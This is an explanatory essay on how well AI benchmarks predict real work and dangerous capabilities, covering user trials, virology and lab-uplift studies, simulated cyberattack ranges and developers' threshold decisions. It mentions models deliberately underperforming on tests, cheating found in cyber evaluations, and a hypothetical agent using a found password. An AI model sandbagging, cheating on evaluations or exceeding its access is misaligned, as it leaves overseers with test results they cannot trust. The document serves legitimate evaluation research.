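- Ranking: a system with a higher exam score is also better at the work.
- Level: a system's exam score shows how much of the work it can do.
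- Use: people get better results with a system that has a higher exam score.

The invented figures below show how the ranking claim can be true while the other two are false. The last column gives the share of property managers who write a correct report on repair costs with each system's help. Without AI, 50 per cent do.

| System | Exam score | Unseen office tasks completed | Managers with a correct report |
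|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 41% | 48% |
| B | 88% | 33% | 55% |
| C | 79% | 18% | 51% |

The exam ranks the systems in the same order as the office tasks do, and the correlation between the two columns is almost exactly 1. But A's exam score of 92 per cent is 51 points higher than the share of office work it can do. The correlation doesn't measure this gap, because it stays the same if every score in a column falls by the same amount. Managers do best with B, perhaps because it asks for a missing ledger when A would guess. A company that bought A for its exam score would get slightly worse reports than it had without AI.

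### Rankings on new tests

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that programs' rankings hold up from one dataset to another, but their absolute scores don't. His essay on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* page draws mainly on image recognition in the 2010s. Programs ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things such as frogs and trucks, as on the much bigger ImageNet. The ImageNet order also held on ImageNot, which researchers had filled with noisy web data to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar sets.

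The clearest example comes from 2019, when Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the programs hardly changed. Koyejo calls a benchmark a compass if it ranks systems correctly, and a certificate if it shows that a system is good enough to use. A developer misled by a bad compass loses some training time, but if a regulator relies on a bad certificate, the harm falls on people who had no part in the test.

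Hardt doesn't think the stability of the ImageNet years extends to language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks. One reason is that nobody outside a company controls what its model trained on, so a weaker model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test. Another is that the overall order depends on how the benchmark combines its parts, and adding weak models to some benchmarks can change the order of the best ones. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that changing the mix of questions made a model's accuracy vary by 3.4 points on average in English and 5.0 in Korean. The overall order stayed much the same, but some neighbouring models changed places.

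Unequal preparation is easier to correct. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same practice for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

Without the extra practice, tau averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked about 76 per cent of model pairs in the same order. With it, tau rose to 0.76, or 88 per cent of pairs. Agreement between two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also found closer agreement between these two sets with a form of practice that needs no separate training questions.

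Much of the disagreement between exams therefore seems to come from preparation. But the corrected ranking is most useful to people who plan to train a model further, and most customers use a model as sold. Zhang and colleagues also tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions.

### How closely scores move together

Models that do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do well on others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice test. The correlation between two kinds averaged 0.64. It ranged from 0.11, between questions about sport and puzzles about liars, to 0.93, between two kinds that both involve recalling details from a list. These results contradict an assumption that *AI Cartography* (2026) finds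 behind many leaderboards, that each benchmark measures a separate ability and that these abilities are uncorrelated.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a higher average correlation of 0.82 for eight well-known benchmarks, including MMLU, though some of the correlations may be based on as few as five models.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) included performance tasks among the twelve benchmarks it analysed, using data from Artificial Analysis' July 2026 leaderboard. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work or involve using tools over many steps. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The four work-like benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

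This is much closer agreement than the correlation of 0.42 that Shavelson and colleagues found between different forms of the same school science tasks. Part of the difference is probably due to the leaderboard including both weak and strong models, since a wide range of ability raises correlations.

When all benchmarks correlate highly with each other, it is hard to tell what any one of them measures. If two mathematics exams both measure mathematical ability, their scores should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with scores on a history quiz. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity. If all three tests correlate equally well, the scores give no evidence of a mathematical ability separate from general skill at tests. Zhu's figures likewise give almost no evidence of a separate skill at work-like tasks.

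### Extracting a general factor

Researchers summarise such correlations with factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. It represents each score as the effect of one or more hidden quantities, called factors, plus an error specific to the test. With one factor, and with all scores converted to a common scale,

score on a test = loading × factor + error

The loading shows how strongly the test depends on the factor. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose three exams have these correlations:

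- mathematics and coding: 0.72
- mathematics and law: 0.63
- coding and law: 0.56

The mathematics exam's loading is then √(0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56), or 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for law. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81 per cent for mathematics and 49 per cent for law.

With more tests, one factor rarely reproduces every correlation exactly, so researchers have to decide how many factors to keep. A common method is to compare the real scores with a same-sized table of random numbers. On Zhu's leaderboard, the main dimension of variation accounted for as much variance as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks, while random data would rarely exceed 1.8. The next dimension accounted for 0.9, well below the 1.6 that random data could produce, so this method kept only one factor.

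*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. But these scores came from Artificial Analysis too, so the result isn't fully independent of Zhu's.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, turns this pattern into a scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues published the underlying method in 2025 as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and, as Zhu notes, put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then chooses these numbers to fit the known scores as closely as possible:

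expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

In an invented example, a model with a capability of 2 is tested on two benchmarks, each with a slope of 1. It should score 73 per cent on the benchmark of difficulty 1 and 12 per cent on the one of difficulty 4. With the formula, researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks that were used. This is useful because developers drop benchmarks once the best models score near the top.

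The index is based on the assumption that one number describes a model well enough, so it can't represent a model that is unusually good at law and poor at coding. A ten-point rise also doesn't correspond to any particular increase in the amount of work a model can do.

### Model size and release date

A general factor summarises the correlations between test scores without explaining them. Larger and newer models tend to do better on most tests, so scores on two benchmarks can rise together even if the benchmarks have little else in common.

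Kearns estimated how each puzzle score rises with model size, measured by number of parameters, and removed that effect from the scores. The average correlation between them fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In his standard factor analysis, one factor explained 72 per cent of the puzzles' shared variance, and he concluded that it was mostly a proxy for size.

His results support a weaker conclusion. Size explained only 47 per cent of the variation in that factor. When he converted the scores to a different scale and left size out of the model, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. The change of scale was therefore enough to remove the dominant factor. A larger model may also simply be more capable, in which case size is a cause of general ability and not a rival explanation.

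Leading companies mostly keep their models' sizes secret, so Zhu used release date instead. In a three-factor version of the analysis, release date explained about half of the variation in the largest factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for this drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so its size is very uncertain. Many entries were the same model at different reasoning settings, and with one entry per model the drop was 24 points.

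If exam scores and office skills both improved every year, they would correlate strongly across three years of models, even if they were unrelated among models released in the same month. Exam scores would then not help a customer choose between this month's models. Zhu therefore advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time.

### Medical advice for the public

To test the use claim, researchers have to study people working with a system. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read one of ten descriptions of someone with a medical problem, and had to say what might be wrong and what the person should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a comparison group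 used whatever they liked, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | About 95% | About 56% |
| People using the models | Under 35% | Under 45% |

People who consulted a model did no better than the comparison group on either question. The models had the medical knowledge, since they named a relevant condition nearly every time they were given the full description. But participants often left out details when describing the problem and didn't always adopt a correct suggestion.

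Neither standard medical exam questions nor conversations with an AI model playing the patient predicted these failures. The simulated conversations were much more like real use than the exam questions, so realism alone didn't make the test a good predictor.

The participants were not ill, and people who are ill may describe their symptoms more carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The trial compared only three models, too few to show whether people do better with models that have higher exam scores. The trial is still strong evidence against assuming that people using a model will do as well as the model does alone.

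### Programmers and their output

A similar comparison is possible in software, because evaluators can measure both a model's coding score and programmers' output. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them time.

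The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. But those models could already make about half or more of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified, and few people would have expected a slowdown from that score. The benchmark doesn't measure the time a programmer spends explaining the task to the model, waiting for it and checking its code.

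Even a real gain in coding speed can shrink before it reaches customers. If writing code takes a share s of the time needed to release a new version, and AI makes that part k times as fast, then

new time ÷ old time = 1 − s + s ÷ k

If coding takes 40 per cent of a software project's time and planning, review and testing take the rest, tripling the speed of coding cuts the total by only 27 per cent. Instant coding would cut it by 40 per cent. A company that counted lines of code could therefore report a threefold gain per hour of coding while its customers saw new versions only slightly more often. A field study needs to specify whether it measures code written, versions released or customers' use of them.

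### Evidence that benchmark authors give

An evaluator who wants to rely on a benchmark could look for its authors' own evidence that it measures what they claim. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often they provide any. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024, and narrowed these down in three steps:

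1. A keyword search for papers about benchmarks and language models left 2,189.
2. GPT-4o mini screened these for relevance, which left 522. On a sample of 50 papers that people had also labelled, its F1 score was 84 per cent.
3. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the rest and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

The reviewers then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their answers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52), so the percentages below are approximate.

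| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Compared results with those from a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Used statistical tests or gave margins of error | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The 53 per cent is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Nearly half of the definitions concerned ideas with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. About 39 per cent of the benchmarks took at least some of their items from easily obtained data, so their scores may not represent the wider set of tasks the authors had in mind.

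The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review. It also ends in 2024, before most of the work-like benchmarks appeared, so it can't show whether their makers do any better.

### The same demand on performance tasks

Makers of performance tasks mostly rely on the tasks' resemblance to real work. GDPval's tasks come from people who do the work, which is good evidence that the content is relevant. But as Messick warned about authenticity, a realistic task can still give a score that doesn't predict results outside the test. OpenAI used win rates and review times to calculate how much time GDPval users might save, without timing staff doing their ordinary work with the models.

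METR's study found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. The study came closer to measuring real results, but it didn't follow what happened to the programs afterwards.

Other research compares one benchmark with another. Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2026) built benchmarks for particular occupations and used them to predict ten models' GDPval scores. In most comparisons, the occupational benchmarks predicted these scores at least as well as general ones did. This shows that tests of similar work agree, but because GDPval is also a test, it can't show that either score predicts performance at work.

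There is therefore little direct evidence that scores on performance tests predict results at work. The main arguments for using these tests instead of exams are their content and the difficulty of passing an unseen task by recall. These are good reasons to expect better predictions, but they don't show how much better.

### Forecasts with and without performance scores

Performance tests are worth their cost only if their scores improve a forecast that already uses exam scores. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity. A correlation between performance scores and later results is not enough to show it, because exam scores may already contain the same information.

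Let r(E) be the correlation of exam scores with later results, r(P) the correlation of performance scores with those results, and r(EP) the correlation between the two kinds of score. The share of the variation in results that a linear forecast can explain with both is

(r(E)² + r(P)² − 2 × r(E) × r(P) × r(EP)) ÷ (1 − r(EP)²)

Suppose exam scores correlate at 0.6 with later results and at 0.8 with scores on a performance test. Exam scores alone then explain 36 per cent of the variation in later results. If performance scores correlate at 0.7 with later results, adding them raises this to 49 per cent. If they correlate at 0.48, adding them explains no more of the variation, though someone who looked only at that correlation might think the performance test was worth paying for.

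Zhu ran a partial version of this test on 96 entries that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu hid the scores for each of the four work-like benchmarks in turn, predicted them from other information, and checked the predictions on entries left out of the fitting.

| Information used in the forecast | Variation explained, average of the four |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
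| Three factors from the other eleven | 81% |

A simple average predicted most of the differences between models on work-like tasks. The three factors did slightly better, and the 95 per cent interval for the improvement excluded zero. But with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well, the three factors did worse than the average. The factors also improved forecasts of the academic benchmarks by about as much, so the gain isn't evidence of a separate ability for paid work.

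The results don't show whether exams could replace performance tasks. Zhu never forecast GDPval from academic tests alone, because the other eleven benchmarks always included three work-like ones. The forecasts also didn't cover real work, since the predicted scores and the scores used to predict them came from the same leaderboard.

A decisive study would need results from outside it, and could follow these steps:

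1. Score each model on exams and on unseen performance tasks before any of the staff use it.
2. Assign the models to staff at random, and record later results, such as how many reports the clients accept and how many hours each report takes.
3. Forecast those results from exam scores and release dates.
4. Add the performance scores, and compare the errors of the two forecasts on models left out of the fitting.

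The main obstacle to measuring the correlation is the small number of models. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, which is too wide to tell a useless test from an excellent one. With forty, the interval is about 0.35 to 0.77. A company is unlikely to find forty models worth trying in the same month, so researchers would have to pool results from several years of releases. They would also have to write new performance tasks each year so that the models being tested had not seen them.

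## Testing dangerous capabilities with questions and with tasks

Developers and governments have to judge from tests, usually before a model's release, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can measure this in real use, the way a company can try several models on office work and count the reports that clients accept.

Developers set capability thresholds in advance and attach requirements to each one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

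Developers publish a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two levels of capability for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons.

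### The cost of each mistake

If a developer wrongly decides that a model is below a threshold, it may release a dangerous model without enough protection, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough idea of the risk. Forecasters considered a future laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

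A developer that wrongly decides a model is above the threshold hinders people who mean no harm. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. OpenAI tightened its limits on cybersecurity requests for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. According to *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (Infobae, 2026), the company admits that this makes both models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

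A developer can loosen a filter that turns out to be too strict, but nobody can undo an outbreak. The developer should therefore act on a fairly small probability of danger. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, L the cost of missing it, and S the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. The expected cost is lower with safeguards if

p > S ÷ (S + L)

If L is 20 times S, the developer should add safeguards whenever p is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. Nobody knows the real ratio, and people who disagree about it can reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

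### An exam and a performance task

In an invented example, a developer initially estimates a 20 per cent chance that its new model can do a harmful task. The developer can test the model with an exam on the relevant knowledge or with a performance task that resembles the harmful one. Among systems that can do the harmful task, 95 per cent pass the exam and 60 per cent pass the performance task. Among those that can't, the figures are 60 per cent and 2 per cent.

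As in the software repair example, the developer multiplies the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result for a capable system divided by its probability for an incapable one.

| Result | Capable systems | Incapable systems | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the exam | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% |
| Fails the exam | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 3% |
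| Passes the performance task | 60% | 2% | 30 | 88% |
| Fails the performance task | 40% | 98% | 0.41 | 9% |

Passing the performance task is much stronger evidence of danger than passing the exam. But failing the exam is stronger evidence of safety than failing the task, because capable systems rarely fail the exam. A developer that acts on any probability of danger above 5 per cent could clear a model based on a failed exam, but not on a failed performance task.

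An evaluator could therefore start with the cheap exam, clear the models that fail it, and give the performance task to the rest. If the two results are independent for models of the same ability, a model that passed the exam but failed the task would have about a 14 per cent chance of having the dangerous capability, and would still need safeguards.

### When the exam stops working

This scheme depends on some models failing the exam. If every model passes, capable or not, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1, and the estimate stays at 20 per cent. The exam can then no longer clear weak models, which was its main use. Leading models already pass many tests of scientific knowledge. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government summary from December 2025, reported that they outperformed researchers with doctorates.

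Failing an exam also clears a model only if the model was trying to pass. A capable model may refuse to answer, or recognise the test and deliberately do badly. If such behaviour lowered the pass rate of capable systems from 95 to 80 per cent, the likelihood ratio of a failure would rise from 0.125 to 0.5. The developer's estimate after a failure would then be 11 per cent instead of 3 per cent, which is too high to clear the model.

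Cheating weakens the evidence from performance tasks. If it let incapable systems pass 20 per cent of the time instead of 2, the ratio for a pass would fall from 30 to 3. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Leaked test items have a similar effect, since they help incapable systems pass. This contamination makes a model look more skilled than it is, which helps a company advertising it, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it leads to the less serious mistake of concluding that a model has a capability it lacks.

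Repeating a performance task can help to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In the example, two independent failures would lower the estimate from 20 per cent to about 4, just below the level for action. But if a poor harness caused both failures, the second provides no new evidence, and the estimate stays at 9 per cent, where it was after the first.

### Virology questions

SecureBio, an American non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), one of the best-known exams for biological risk. Its questions cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, which makes them harder to answer from a textbook. They leave out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the VCT as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

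Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test. Biology novices with AI help scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

The novices, who may have used older models, got only about half as many answers right as the latest models did alone. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people using medical chatbots fell even further short of the models' own performance. A threshold such as CB-1 concerns what a person can do with a model's help, so the model's own score is the wrong measure for it.

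Scores from different reports may also cover different questions. Hindustan Times reports that the test has 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the total as 279 and uses only the 107 that don't need images.

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models of mid-2025, without the safety filters that normally block risky requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions working without human guidance on five tasks that represent parts of making a virus. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

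| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first two differences were not statistically significant. The third was, but comparing only people who stayed to the end is less reliable than comparing everyone the researchers randomly assigned. Completion was also higher among participants with AI at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

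Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Uplift, the improvement people get from using AI, could therefore be negative, or large enough to more than double the success rate.

The main result is weak evidence of safety because so few people in either group completed the sequence. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

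If AI had doubled the odds, the trial would still have found no significant effect 64 per cent of the time. If AI had no effect, the trial would have found no significant effect about 95 per cent of the time, assuming the usual 5 per cent rate of false alarms. The likelihood ratio of a null result is therefore 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or 0.67, so the result should only slightly reduce belief in a doubling. For a tripling the ratio is 0.28, so the result is stronger evidence against a tripling.

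### Why the virology exam and the trial differ

Hong and colleagues suggested that exam questions, which experts write in technical language, make models look more useful to novices than they are. Experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, but many participants may have been unable to do either. Forty per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements.

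Other evidence suggests that the physical work was a large part of the difficulty. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices did eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents multi-step biology tasks that involve software tools, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. Models therefore do well at both questions and multi-step work, at least when the work happens on a computer.

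A later analysis of the trial's records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), complicates this explanation. It examined a task that began with a planning step at the computer. Sixty participants with AI got far enough to request materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. According to their laboratory notebooks, only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded.

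Of the 29 who started with a good plan, 41 per cent succeeded at the bench, compared with 21 per cent of all 56. Some of the failures that had looked like a lack of hand skills may therefore have come from wrong advice. The 29 may also have been better than average in the laboratory, in which case 41 per cent overstates how many of the others would have succeeded with a better plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so the trial is a poor guide to current models, as Hong and colleagues had warned it would become. But better advice in a transcript doesn't show that a novice would act on it correctly, and Rodriguez and colleagues leave a laboratory trial with newer models to future work.

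The analysis came from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Mak was also one of three SecureBio scientists who had argued a few days earlier that inexperience is a weak barrier. Their paper, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), says that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The low completion rates in both groups count somewhat against this claim, though eight weeks of part-time work is less than a determined person might spend.

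### Simulated company networks

Evaluators can test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks more directly than biological ones, because they can build a realistic target and let the model attack it. AISI uses both short problems and whole networks. In a short problem, called a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a weakness in a small system and retrieve hidden text. The model acts instead of answering a question, but each problem tests only one skill.

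In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model solved 73 per cent of expert-level problems. No model had solved any before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

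If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a success rate of about 96 per cent on each step to finish three times in ten, by the earlier formula for full passes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a scoring method that groups the steps into nine milestones and gives credit for progress. These partial scores show improvement earlier than full completions do, which is useful to an institute that wants some warning.

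AISI has since tested newer models and harder networks:

| Network | Date | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
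| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from 7 to 65 per cent, so the rise from three to six could be luck. But a threshold decision often depends on whether a model can do something at all. An incapable model would hardly ever finish a 32-step attack by chance, so even one genuine success is strong evidence that the model can do it.

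Failures were less informative. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial system, and in April Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial equipment. AISI noted that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking that equipment. A month later, a newer version of the model completed the attack. The newer version was stronger, so the April model may have been unable to complete it, but a developer who had relied on the April failure would soon have been wrong about the model's successor.

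Meanwhile, the short problems had stopped distinguishing the best models from one another. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, even with a tight limit on how much text the models could produce, Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these problems on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. With no limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

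The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Success on them showed that a model could attack a small, weakly protected network. AISI built Zero Energy to be harder, with strong security controls and no planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Performance tasks can therefore become too easy, just as questions can, and they take far more work to replace.

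Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 42.6 hours and a cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Time and cost can still distinguish two models that both succeed. They also affect how serious the threat is, since almost anyone can afford an attack that costs $168.

The conditions favoured the models in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work in the simulation. A fault in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result should not count as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift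 in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

AISI nevertheless calls its findings a floor, because a better harness, a larger budget or a human helper could improve on them. The test probably understates what the models could do on that network, but may overstate what they could do on a defended one.

### Decisions in system cards

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI had not finished its tests, but it paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. A company could take the same precaution if it thought there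 was only a 5 per cent chance that its model had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in September, using several kinds of evidence. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5 per cent. Because these flaws are public, some of Astra's score could come from recall.

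A second benchmark used flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra's knowledge cutoff is 30 April, so it can't have read about them in training, but it still outperformed Sol. During testing, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts leading a separate test found that it could break into a hardened browser through unknown flaws. This result is close to the definition of the Critical level, and no exam score could have provided the same evidence.

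Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later succeeded in 53.5 per cent of attempts on the benchmark of recent flaws, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. If the newer model's training data runs past June, part of its lead could come from exposure to the flaws.

Outside tests showed the limits of the first Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that it solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once. On scenarios that require a whole attack, its average success rate was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for Sol. The score of 20 out of 22 isn't directly comparable with the 59 per cent average, because it counts a challenge as solved if even one of several attempts succeeds. Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges on real software, and Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also failed to solve the 15 hardest. These failures didn't prevent a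 Critical rating, because finding unknown flaws in secure systems is enough to meet the definition.

In biology, developers have less direct evidence. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. No exam can settle whether a model could help develop a new weapon, because there are no known answers to grade against.

Anthropic therefore asked teams of experts to work with Mythos 5.2 on two open-ended scientific scenarios, and graders scored their reports. The blogger thezvi quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work in an earlier model's reports. In the scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored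 more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. Anthropic did not change its answer of "no" on CB-2.

The low feasibility scores support that decision, though a real group could spend months on a plan instead of 16 hours. thezvi agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic hasn't explained what score would have crossed the threshold. If a developer sets the threshold only after seeing the results, it can always find a reason to say the model didn't reach it.

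*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI kept its High rating for biology when GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower than before on the relevant tests. thezvi worried that the model might have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. Even without that suspicion, a small drop would be a poor reason to remove safeguards, because missing a dangerous capability is much more harmful than wrongly reporting one.

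## Testing safe conduct by what systems say and by what they do

A model that can break into a company's network might never do so without permission, so evaluators test conduct separately from capability. They can ask a system how it would behave, or give it a chance to misbehave during a task and record what it does.

Knowing a rule, endorsing it when asked and following it during a task are different. In an invented example, an agent is preparing a property manager's report on repair costs, and the company forbids using a colleague's password.

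| What the evaluator tests | Method | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent knows the rule | Ask whether an agent may use a colleague's password that it finds in a file | Whether it would follow the rule |
| Whether it endorses the rule | Ask whether it would ever use such a password | Whether it would resist when the password is useful |
| Whether it keeps the rule | Lock the ledger that the agent needs and leave the password in a nearby file | Whether it would do the same elsewhere, or when it doesn't suspect a test |

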